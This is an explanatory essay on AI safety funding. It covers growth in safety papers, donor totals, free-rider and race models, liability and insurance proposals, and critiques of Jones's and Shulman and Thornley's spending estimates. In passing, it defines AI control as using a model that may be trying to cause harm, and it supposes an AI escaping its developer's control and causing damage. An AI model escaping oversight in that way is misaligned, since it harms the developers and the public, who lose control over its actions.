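The number of safety papers rose 111-fold between 2019 and 2026. Safety's share of all conference papers is a better measure because the conferences grew more than fourfold, and that share rose 25-fold.

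Random mistakes by the model can't explain this increase. It labelled only nine of the 2019 papers, or one in 300, as safety research. Even if all nine labels were wrong, the same error rate would have produced about 40 wrong labels among the 2026 papers, not 999. A change in the kinds of papers people write is harder to rule out. Many ordinary papers now deal with language models and use words such as "alignment", so the model may mislabel them more often than the 2019 papers. Training models for alignment is the second-largest topic among the safety papers, with 457, and the hardest to distinguish from product development. People could test the labels by reading random samples of papers from 2019 and 2026 without seeing the model's labels.

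Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers. Only nine papers are about AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Conferences are a poor guide to this kind of work because much of it appears in preprints, company reports and blog posts.

The researchers also searched the full texts for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the 9 safety papers from 2019 (56%) had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text the researchers could get (16%). The number of papers with a link grew thirtyfold, while the number without one grew from 4 to 804. The 2019 percentage is unreliable because it is based on so few papers. The researchers also think their search missed about a tenth of the links to organisations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

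So most of the growth in conference papers came from people outside the organisations that safety donors usually support. Open Philanthropy is by far the most frequently credited charitable funder, but it appears in the acknowledgments of only 120 papers, about one in twenty. Donors may have helped indirectly by paying for early work that made the subject respectable. But much of this research might have happened without them, since language models gave thousands of researchers a new reason to study what such systems do wrong. In that case, totals based on philanthropy understate the amount of safety research and may exaggerate its dependence on donors.

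### A total of nearly $3 billion

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and critic of AI safety campaigns, has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. Fortune (2025) reports that she traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI to a small group of donors: Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In October 2026 she published a map showing nearly $3 billion in funding for the field.

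That total combines past grants with projections, so it isn't what the field spends in a year. Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2024 and 2025 and its projection for 2026, for example, add up to about $1.5 billion, but it committed only $168 million in 2024. When it published these figures, about two thirds of the $1.5 billion was either still a projection or had been committed only a few months earlier.

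Figures for past grants can be unreliable too. Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund promised roughly $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and some recipients had to give money back, but a list of announced grants would still show the full amount.

A running total is a reasonable way to study how much a few donors have influenced the debate about AI, which is Weiss-Blatt's main interest. It is much less useful for judging whether safety research is underfunded, because it covers several years and includes campaigning as well as research. Spread evenly over ten years, $3 billion would be $300 million a year, which is less than Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026.

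## Why might companies and governments spend too little on safety?

The growth in safety spending doesn't show whether the field now gets enough. Economists have argued that companies tend to spend too little on research because whoever pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Richard Nelson made this argument about basic science in 1959. Kenneth Arrow developed it in 1962, adding that research results are hard to predict, which puts off investors who can't spread the risk.

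Rivals can "free-ride" on a company's discoveries, as the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) puts it. According to Lumen Learning's *Why the Private Sector Underinvests in Innovation*, the inventor typically gets a third to a half of an innovation's total economic benefits. If a project costs $100 million and is worth $250 million to society, the inventor can expect between $83 million and $125 million. At the lower end of that range, a company would turn the project down.

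Companies still do a great deal of research, because capturing half of a large benefit is often enough to make a project profitable. The essay *R and D is a huge externality so why do markets do so much* puts private research spending at $463 billion a year and public spending at $138 billion, but argues that the total is probably still far too low. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) acknowledges serious theoretical objections to public support for research, but concludes from the evidence that too little research would be done without it.

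Companies pay for RLHF because it improves their products, so the shortage of safety research that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts is mainly in exploratory work, such as attempts to design systems with provable safety guarantees. A patent would let a company charge others to use a safety technique, but rivals that refused to pay would release less safe models, and bystanders would bear the risk.

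### Five developers who would all gain by paying

Suppose there are n identical AI developers, and every dollar spent on shared safety research is worth b dollars to each of them, or nb dollars to the whole group. If b is below 1 and nb is above 1, no developer has a financial reason to pay for the research, although they would all gain if they all paid.

Let n be 5 and b be 0.30, so that each dollar of research is worth $1.50 to the group. Every developer can either contribute $100 million or contribute nothing:

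| Developers that pay | Gain or loss for each that pays | Gain for each that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +$50 million | – |
| 4 | +$20 million | $120 million |
| 3 | −$10 million | $90 million |
| 1 | −$70 million | $30 million |
| 0 | – | $0 |

A developer is $70 million better off keeping its money, whatever the other four do. So nobody pays, and each developer misses out on $50 million.

Real companies do fund some safety research, and the model can account for this by letting returns diminish, as they usually do. Suppose b is 100 ÷ R, where R is the group's total spending in millions of dollars. One developer would keep spending until the total reached $100 million, when its next dollar would bring back exactly a dollar. The five together would gain from continuing until the total reached $500 million. Voluntary spending is therefore a fifth of the best amount for the group, and the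 best amount for society is higher still if the research also protects people outside the industry.

Governments have a similar problem, because research done in one country can prevent disasters in others. Imagine that a dollar of research prevents $3 of expected losses worldwide, and that each country's share of the losses matches its share of the world economy. A country with a quarter of the world economy gains 75 cents and a country with 3% gains 9 cents, so neither has a selfish reason to pay. If the dollar prevented $5 of losses, the larger country would gain $1.25 and might pay, while the smaller one could let the larger one fund the research.

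The size of a country's economy is a poor guide to how much its government spends on AI safety. Britain has a much smaller economy than the United States, yet its AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. One likely reason is that a government gets some benefits that other countries can't share, such as expert staff who can advise ministers, early access to new models and a better chance of attracting AI companies. But those benefits give it little reason to consider the losses its research prevents in other countries.

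### Racing to be first

A company may skip a free safety technique if applying it takes time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

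A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins and has no reason to cut corners. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team holds back as long as:

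s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ ÷ e

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, it could be completely safe.

If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose the same level of safety. When capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that level is 1 ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1. The average chance of disaster is then:

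| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 61% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% |

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race to build AI and finds that the danger increases with more teams, more enmity between them and, surprisingly, more information about where they stand. A team that knows it is just behind can tell how little safety it has to give up to win, while a team that doesn't know its position improves its odds only slightly by cutting a few corners. The danger is lower when skill matters more than risk-taking. In the model, for example, four bitter rivals who knew nothing about their positions would all choose complete safety if capabilities ranged from 0 to 4.

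The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has one winner and one round, and the teams can't make agreements. According to the online reference page *AI race*, the model applies to any technology where the first team gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and can go faster by relaxing its precautions. Whether AI meets the first condition is debatable, since several companies now sell similar AI models and coming second can be profitable. Safety research could change the second condition by finding precautions that take less time. Information about a rival's capability makes cheating more tempting, but being able to check a rival's precautions could make an agreement possible.

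### When safety is good for business

Companies have some reason to invest in safety, because customers may avoid unsafe products and courts can make companies pay for the harm they cause. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how strong these pressures are. In the paper's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. These firms might be travel agencies whose customer service chatbots could embarrass them by giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking.

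The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. It then negotiates a fee with each firm separately, the firms decide how much to spend on safety themselves, and finally they compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit sold is:

a + h ÷ (k + p^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost when the model is perfectly trained, and h is how expensive accidents are. The firm collects k examples for safety training and the provider collects p. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general examples transfer to the firm's task, and β reflects how quickly accidents fall as training increases.

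Competition affects safety spending in two opposite ways. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so firms usually spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With five firms, products that are moderate substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, each firm aims for 53% more safety training than that level. However, more competitors also leave each firm with fewer sales to protect. Increasing the number of firms from two to ten, all else equal, lowers each firm's target by a third. Making the products more alike lowers the target at first, then raises it once they are close substitutes.

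The provider faces a version of the five developers' free-rider problem. Its safety work helps every firm, but it recovers only part of the benefit in fees. If it has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, and ρ is 0.5, it spends about a quarter of what would be best for the industry, as long as the firms still do some safety work themselves. The firms would gain by paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates alone.

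Tsoy shows in a theoretical model that markets can pay for a lot of safety work without regulation. The paper has no data on what companies spend, and the model covers only fairly minor accidents that more training can reduce, not catastrophes.

### Disasters larger than a company

Companies have good commercial reasons to make their products reliable. Chatbots sometimes make up facts, which discourages banks and other cautious customers, so a company that solved this problem would gain a large advantage. But as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out, preventing rare disasters that mostly hurt outsiders brings no reliable advantage over competitors, and a start-up that is losing money may worry more about falling behind next year than about such a disaster.

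Courts can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what it owns. Take a company with $300 billion in assets, and assume that courts always hold it responsible:

| | Large accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | $20 billion | $3 trillion |
| Chance per year | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected damage per year | $200 million | $3 billion |
| Company's expected payment per year | $200 million | $300 million |
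| Yearly cost of a safeguard that halves the chance | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly saving for society | $100 million | $1.5 billion |
| Yearly saving for the company | $100 million | $150 million |

The company would pay for the safeguard against the large accident, which saves it twice what the safeguard costs, but not for the one against the catastrophe, even though society would gain $500 million a year from it. If humanity went extinct, no court would be left to award damages, although the company's owners and staff would at least have a reason to prevent extinction to protect their own lives.

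Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines whether AI companies could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In 2025, large technology companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft clearly could, while many start-ups probably could not. Trout concluded that limited assets were less of a problem than the race for market share and the spillovers from safety research. That conclusion is reasonable for a $20 billion accident, but it doesn't apply to damage in the trillions.

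A disaster at one company could also ruin the reputation of the whole industry, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did for American nuclear power. A company's competitors therefore share the benefits of its caution.

Trout's article also cites a survey of machine learning experts in which 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the question's examples of safety research included biased algorithms, about as many wanted a higher priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout thinks this suggests that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. The survey is modest evidence, because respondents did not have to say what should get less priority.

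### What companies have done

If this reasoning is right, companies should be most likely to break safety promises that are expensive and hard for outsiders to check. In 2023, OpenAI made a promise of this kind when it pledged 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team. The team worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, a problem with few immediate customers. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, said when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to giving it the promised share.

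Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of the company's computing would have shrunk as the company added more, because the 20% applied only to computing secured by July 2023. If capacity grew tenfold by 2027, the team would have had about 2% of it.

This single case fits the theory but doesn't prove it. OpenAI published no figures on how much computing the team used. The company was also in turmoil after its board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and soon reinstated him. Some of the team's research may also have continued after it was disbanded. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also cites press reports of companies that rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them only after releasing a model. Rushed testing is a better example of the effect competition can have, because testing directly delays a product.

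The industry leaders who backed a slower pace in September 2026 behaved roughly as the race model would predict. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead, but if all of them slow down, each can be more careful and keep its position. However, the leaders give up little by asking for a joint slowdown, so their budgets would be better evidence of their priorities than their statements are.

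### Grants and matching funds

A government can solve the five developers' problem by paying for the research itself, but it has to choose the research carefully. In the version with diminishing returns, the developers spend $100 million without government help. If the government gives $50 million for the same work, they cut their own spending by $50 million and the total doesn't change. If it gives $500 million, they stop spending and the total rises by $400 million. Grants achieve more per dollar when they support work that no company would have paid for, such as research on catastrophes or safety methods that are years from being useful.

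Matching funds give the companies a reason to pay. In the version where b is 0.30, if the government covered just over 70 cents of every dollar, each developer would pay slightly less than the 30 cents it gets back. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests a more complex scheme called quadratic financing, which gives larger top-ups to projects with more contributors. The total for a project is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers each give $4 million, the project gets (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)², or $100 million, of which the government pays $80 million. If one developer gives $20 million alone, the government adds nothing.

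With five equal contributors, an extra dollar from one of them brings the project about $5. In the diminishing-returns version, each developer therefore keeps contributing until the total reaches $500 million, the best amount for the group. The scheme also lets companies choose the projects, which helps if they know more about the technical problems than officials do. But a company could cheat by posing as several contributors, or by agreeing with another company to support each other's projects. And the scheme reflects only what the research is worth to the developers. Trout would address this by making developers pay for the risks they create.

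### Liability and compulsory insurance

Stricter liability would make safety research worth more to the companies that have to pay for accidents. Which company a court holds responsible matters less. In Tsoy's model, moving part of the existing liability from firms to their provider doesn't change safety spending, because the provider raises its fees. New liability usually increases safety spending if training can prevent the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost shrinks the business and can reduce safety spending.

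Liability also does little to prevent damage too large for a company to pay for. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that are signs of a larger danger. If an AI escaped its developer's control and did $1 million of damage, for example, a court might order the developer to pay far more because the next escape could be much worse. Trout objects that this would be a new use of punitive damages and might be unconstitutional in the US. He also thinks judges and juries would struggle to estimate how closely an accident was related to a possible catastrophe.

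Compulsory insurance would make companies pay for a possible disaster in advance. If insurers charged riskier developers more, a company could save money every year by being careful. But insurance can also make companies careless, because someone else pays for the damage. It therefore helps only if insurers can check what their customers do. Insurers sometimes pay for safety research too. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles and develops safety improvements. A few large insurers can organise this more easily than millions of drivers could.

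AI companies are unlikely to buy this kind of cover voluntarily. Existing policies usually exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and insurers have started to exclude AI risks as well. Trout recommends a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that the developers jointly own. That insurer would keep more of the benefit of its safety research, because its customers would include most of the industry. Private cover would still run out at about $20 billion. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although he says it didn't fund his research.

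For larger disasters, Trout proposes that governments act as the insurer and charge developers a fee each time they train a very large model. If experts thought a model had a 0.01% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the fee would be $1 billion, and a safeguard that halved the risk would save the developer $500 million. The fee would give the developer a reason to prevent a disaster it could never pay for. If the disaster were human extinction, the government couldn't pay either, and the fee would be a tax on risk.

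Estimating the risk is the hard part. Trout would survey independent experts and the developers, and pay more for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty if respondents expect most others to be honest. But honest experts can still be wrong, and if they put the chance at 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the fee would be $10 billion. A fee that is easier to calculate might do little for safety. The US government used to charge nuclear plants a fee based on their maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run them more carefully.

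Governments may also hesitate to charge such fees for the same reason companies hesitate to slow down. If only one country charged $1 billion per training run, developers might train their models elsewhere, and that country would still be exposed to the danger.

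## How much should be spent on reducing the risks of AI?

Free-riding can explain why too little money goes to safety, but how much would be enough depends on the danger, the value of the lives at stake and what the money can achieve. The economist Charles Jones, who had earlier compared AI-driven growth with the risk of extinction, tries to combine these factors in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He assumes that people will develop advanced AI anyway and asks what share of its income a society should spend on making a catastrophe less likely.

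### A 1% risk at $10 million a life

US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The money would protect all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40 or more, so it makes sense to spread the cost. Over two decades, it comes to $5,000 per person each year, or roughly 6% of GDP.

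Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life. They derive it from what people will pay for small reductions in risk, so it isn't the price at which anyone would agree to die. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to find out what people will pay: ask them, or look at what they spend on products such as smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die.

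Applying this value to a 1% risk is questionable, because that risk is 100 times larger than the 1 in 10,000 in the example. Few people could pay $100,000, however much they valued their lives. Jones's second benchmark is the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He claims only that people accept large losses to avoid risks of this size, not that this was the right amount.

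### Jones's model

The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, and real spending might remove only part of it. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk for T years. At the end of that time there is a single chance, δ, that AI kills everyone. If it doesn't, they live out their lives and can spend everything on themselves. The best share of income to spend on reducing the risk, s, satisfies:

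s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a value of $10 million makes v about 180. Jones first tries 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, both of which he considers low. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, and the best share of GDP to spend is also close to 1.8%.

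Since η and δ both change as a society spends more, Jones also needs a formula for the risk. With his symbols slightly rearranged, it is:

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(T × s)]

The risk without any spending is δ₀. Spending could remove at most a share φ of that risk, and one full year's GDP would eliminate a fraction ξ of the removable part. Total spending, measured in years of GDP, is T × s. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both 0.5, and T is ten years. Spending one year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending would lower it below 0.5%.

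These are the best levels of spending that Jones reports when he changes one assumption at a time:

| Case | Best spending per year, % of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
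| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Catastrophe possible in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Catastrophe possible in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 | 0.56% |

More effective spending can lower the best share to spend, because a society then needs less money to remove most of the removable risk. The last row adds a future generation as large as today's population, with each life worth twice the remaining life of an average American. This triples what is at stake but less than doubles spending, because each additional dollar removes less risk and leaves people with less to live on.

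Because nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random ones, including starting risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the simulations and zero in about 33%. Counting one future generation raised the average to 18.4% and lowered the proportion of simulations where the best amount was zero to 15%.

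Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of risk reduction. Starting from the baseline, this happens if money can remove only a fifth as much of the risk, if spending is only a fifth as effective, or if the starting risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

### A problem with the ten-year total

The baseline result conflicts with another of Jones's figures. He calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years removes only two thirds of that risk, so the benefit is worth about 40% of one year's GDP, but the spending costs 158%, about four times as much.

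The likely cause is a units error in the March 2025 draft that gives these figures. The model treats the decade as one period, so it should compare the value of a life with ten years of consumption. The draft uses one year's consumption instead, which makes life look ten times as valuable relative to the cost. Correcting this has the same effect on the best share of GDP to spend as dividing the starting risk by ten. The baseline is then equivalent to the 0.1% case, in which Jones says the best amount is zero. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the starting risk must be about 2.4% to justify any spending. A 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP, and a 10% risk justifies 15.8%.

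The correction would also lower the average in the simulations and increase the number of zeros. But Jones has kept to his conclusions. The abstract of the published chapter says that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, and in an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school he again gave an average of about 8%.

The corrected result of zero doesn't show that governments should spend nothing, because it assumes that society must spend an entire year's GDP, about $31 trillion, to halve the removable risk. Jones has no data for that assumption, and the first few billion dollars might reduce risk far more per dollar. The rough formula with η fixed at 0.01 still supports some spending after the same correction, though the best share falls from 1.8% to 0.18% of GDP, or about $56 billion a year.

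A break-even calculation needs fewer assumptions. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost about $9,000 per American. At $10 million a life, the spending breaks even if it lowers each person's risk of death by 0.09 percentage points, for instance from 1% to 0.91%. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, it would lower that risk only to about 0.97%. Whether 1% of GDP is too much therefore depends on a difference of a few hundredths of a percentage point, which nobody can measure.

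### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with much smaller sums. They consider a package of measures the US government could take against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. The measures include vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, a network to monitor waste water for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade.

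They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war), they put the chance of one at about 1.85% per decade. That gives each American about a 1% risk of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points and work out the benefit:

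- A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
- For 330 million Americans, that means 181,500 lives saved on average.
- At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit comes ten years after the spending, and a benefit loses 7% of its value for each year of delay, it is worth $646 billion today.

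Under these cautious assumptions, the benefit is 1.6 times the cost. The authors think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

The calculation gives no weight to anyone outside the US. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package would pay for itself even if future generations didn't count. Shulman and Thornley therefore think governments can do without longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a major priority. They object to the argument from future generations because, if the loss of all future people is an overwhelming moral loss, a government should impose severe hardship on its citizens to reduce the risk of extinction even slightly, and voters would reject that.

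They also expect the extra hardship to reduce the risk only slightly further. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. A programme that halves either chance cuts the total to 0.5%. Once that programme is running, another that halves the other chance removes only 0.25 percentage points more. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already justify funding the most effective programmes, which leaves less risk for expensive ones to remove. If citizens do want to pay to protect the distant future, the government can fund that too. At $5 a year per American, it could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors could rebuild.

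AI is a small part of this plan. Shulman and Thornley budget up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, or $1 billion a year. When they wrote, they estimated that less than $100 million a year was spent on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, so they were calling for at least ten times as much. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to commit about $1 billion in 2026. Their argument therefore strongly supports the growth that has already happened, but it doesn't show that AI safety needs hundreds of billions of dollars.

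It also doesn't test the AI measures separately, and a package can pass even if one part of it is a waste. By the same cautious method, $10 billion for AI safety would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. The required reduction is small, though no one has shown that a given research programme would achieve it.

### Is safety underfunded by a factor of a thousand?

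In October 2025, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum used Jones's paper to claim a much larger shortfall. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, put global spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million and concluded that the US alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so three of them make a thousand.)

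The starting figure was too low even for 2024, when Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million. In 2026, private donors might give about $1.8 billion and the British and American government institutes have about $90 million (before the new British money), or roughly $1.9 billion in all:

| Proposed spending per year | Multiple of $100 million | Multiple of $1.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (about a third of 1% of US GDP) | 1,000 | 53 |
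| $310 billion (1% of US GDP) | 3,100 | 163 |
| $2.5 trillion (8.1% of US GDP) | 25,000 | 1,300 |

The first row comes from August 2025 slides in which Jones called $100 billion a year straightforward to justify. With 2026 spending, safety is still underfunded by a factor of more than a thousand only if the right amount is close to the average in Jones's simulations. His mix-up of units affects that average more directly than any other figure.

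The $1.9 billion figure could be too high or too low. If half of the donors' money doesn't reach researchers until later years, 1% of GDP would be about 300 times actual spending. If AI companies spend $2 billion on their own safety teams, it would be about 80 times.

A more basic problem is that the two sides of the comparison measure different things. Jones counts as mitigation anything that costs society something and makes a catastrophe less likely. His Covid-19 benchmark is lost output, and his slides mention slowing AI down and focusing on narrow AI, for example in medicine, as possible strategies. If slower AI development cost the US 1% of GDP, that would count as $310 billion a year of mitigation spending, even if the country awarded no research grants. Vaccines against an AI-designed virus would count too. The $1.9 billion figure excludes nearly all of these costs.

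Some economists think the wider kinds of mitigation matter most. Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper, writes in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence at present is to slow AI progress dramatically. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York doubts that anyone can separate spending on mitigation from decisions about how fast to develop AI. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* also compares AI risk to climate change. The US spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on mitigating or preventing climate change, and most of that is not for research. So even if society should spend 1% of GDP on AI risk, research grants might be a small part of the total.

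### A third of AI research budgets

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed the simpler rule that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety. If companies' AI research budgets add up to $72.5 billion a year (the earlier hypothetical tenth of capital spending), a third is about $24 billion. That is nearly 13 times the $1.9 billion from donors and government institutes, but well below Jones's figures and less than a tenth of 1% of US GDP.

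A funder guided by marginal returns has no general reason to give safety a third of the funding, or the same share every year, because the best split depends on what additional money would achieve in each field.

A fixed share can be right in special cases. Suppose the value of AI research depends on spending on capabilities, C, and on safety, S, in this way:

value = C^(2/3) × S^(1/3)

With these exponents, the best share for safety is always one third, whether the budget is $90 million or $90 billion. Spending 30 out of a total of 90 on safety gives about 22% more value than spending 9. But the best share depends directly on the exponents. If they were 0.9 and 0.1, it would be a tenth, and no study has measured them for AI.

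A share is also a sensible target if safety work has to keep pace with capabilities. A company that trains models ten times as large might need ten times as much computing to test and study them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* assumes that learning about safety depends on the share of computing that goes to it, not on the amount. This is plausible for testing, which developers have to repeat for every new model, but less so for a mathematical method that works equally well on models of any size.

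In computer security, Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, an organisation should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on protecting itself, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. This number is close to Bengio's third, but it is a maximum share of the expected loss, whereas Bengio's is a minimum share of a research budget. For a company that spends $900 million on AI research, the one-third rule would require at least $300 million. If the company's expected loss from accidents is $30 million, Gordon and Loeb's limit is only about $11 million. If the expected loss to society is $30 billion, the limit is about $11 billion, more than the company's entire research budget.

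The best argument for a fixed share may be that the five developers in the free-rider example could agree on one more easily than on an estimate of the danger, and that the amount they spend would rise automatically as they grow.

But a company could meet much of the target by relabeling existing work as safety research. If it already spends 25% of its research budget on RLHF and on making its products more reliable, and counts all of that as safety, it has to find only another 8%. The rule would also let a company halve its safety research when it halved its capabilities research, even if its existing models were still dangerous. An agreement would therefore need a list of what counts as safety research and an outside auditor. A minimum dollar amount might also help.

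### When the inputs are guesses

Jones's starting risk of 1% is lower than many experts' estimates. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Lashkari gives several reasons to be cautious about such answers, including overconfidence and sensitivity to how a question is framed. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, who complained that many of the questions reflected the perspective of people already worried about existential risk.

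Random simulations don't solve this problem. Jones's average of 8.1% reflects his decision to draw starting risks evenly between 0% and 2%. When he allowed them to reach 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. But not knowing the risk doesn't justify spending nothing. Lashkari mentions the alternative of considering a range of plausible probabilities and choosing the policy that does best under the worst of them. This usually favours more spending on protection, though the results depend on which probabilities one considers plausible.

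The effect of the spending is harder to guess than the size of the risk, and it could be negative. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that many people who try to reduce AI risk accuse one another of making it worse, and feared that $100 billion a year could do more harm than good. In Jones's formula, spending can never increase the risk. A funder could raise spending in stages and check the results of each, which would also show how much money the field can use well.

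### Other ways to save lives

Another commenter on the post noted that charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective giving, save a life in poor countries for about $5,000. The $10 million in Jones's calculation is 2,000 times as much. A project that only just passes a US cost-benefit test can therefore be a very poor choice for a donor who cares equally about people everywhere.

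The donor should also count everyone whom AI safety might save. At $5,000 a life, $10 billion would save 2 million people. For $10 billion of safety work to save as many on average, it would have to lower the risk of extinction, which would kill 8.2 billion people, by about 1 in 4,100. That is roughly 16 times the reduction of 1 in 65,000 that would satisfy the US government on Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions. The required reduction would be smaller if future generations count, or if the charities could not spend another $10 billion equally well.

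The post's author replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who use the $10 million figure and usually count only their own citizens. For them, the relevant alternatives are measures such as road safety and pollution rules.

Governments may value protection from extinction much less than those rules suggest. Judith Chevalier, an economist who commented on Jones's paper, compares AI with asteroids in *Existential AI risk* (2025). She estimates that US asteroid defence has cost about $3 billion and lowered the chance of a disaster for Americans by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. For 340 million people, that is about 4,100 lives at roughly $750,000 each, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

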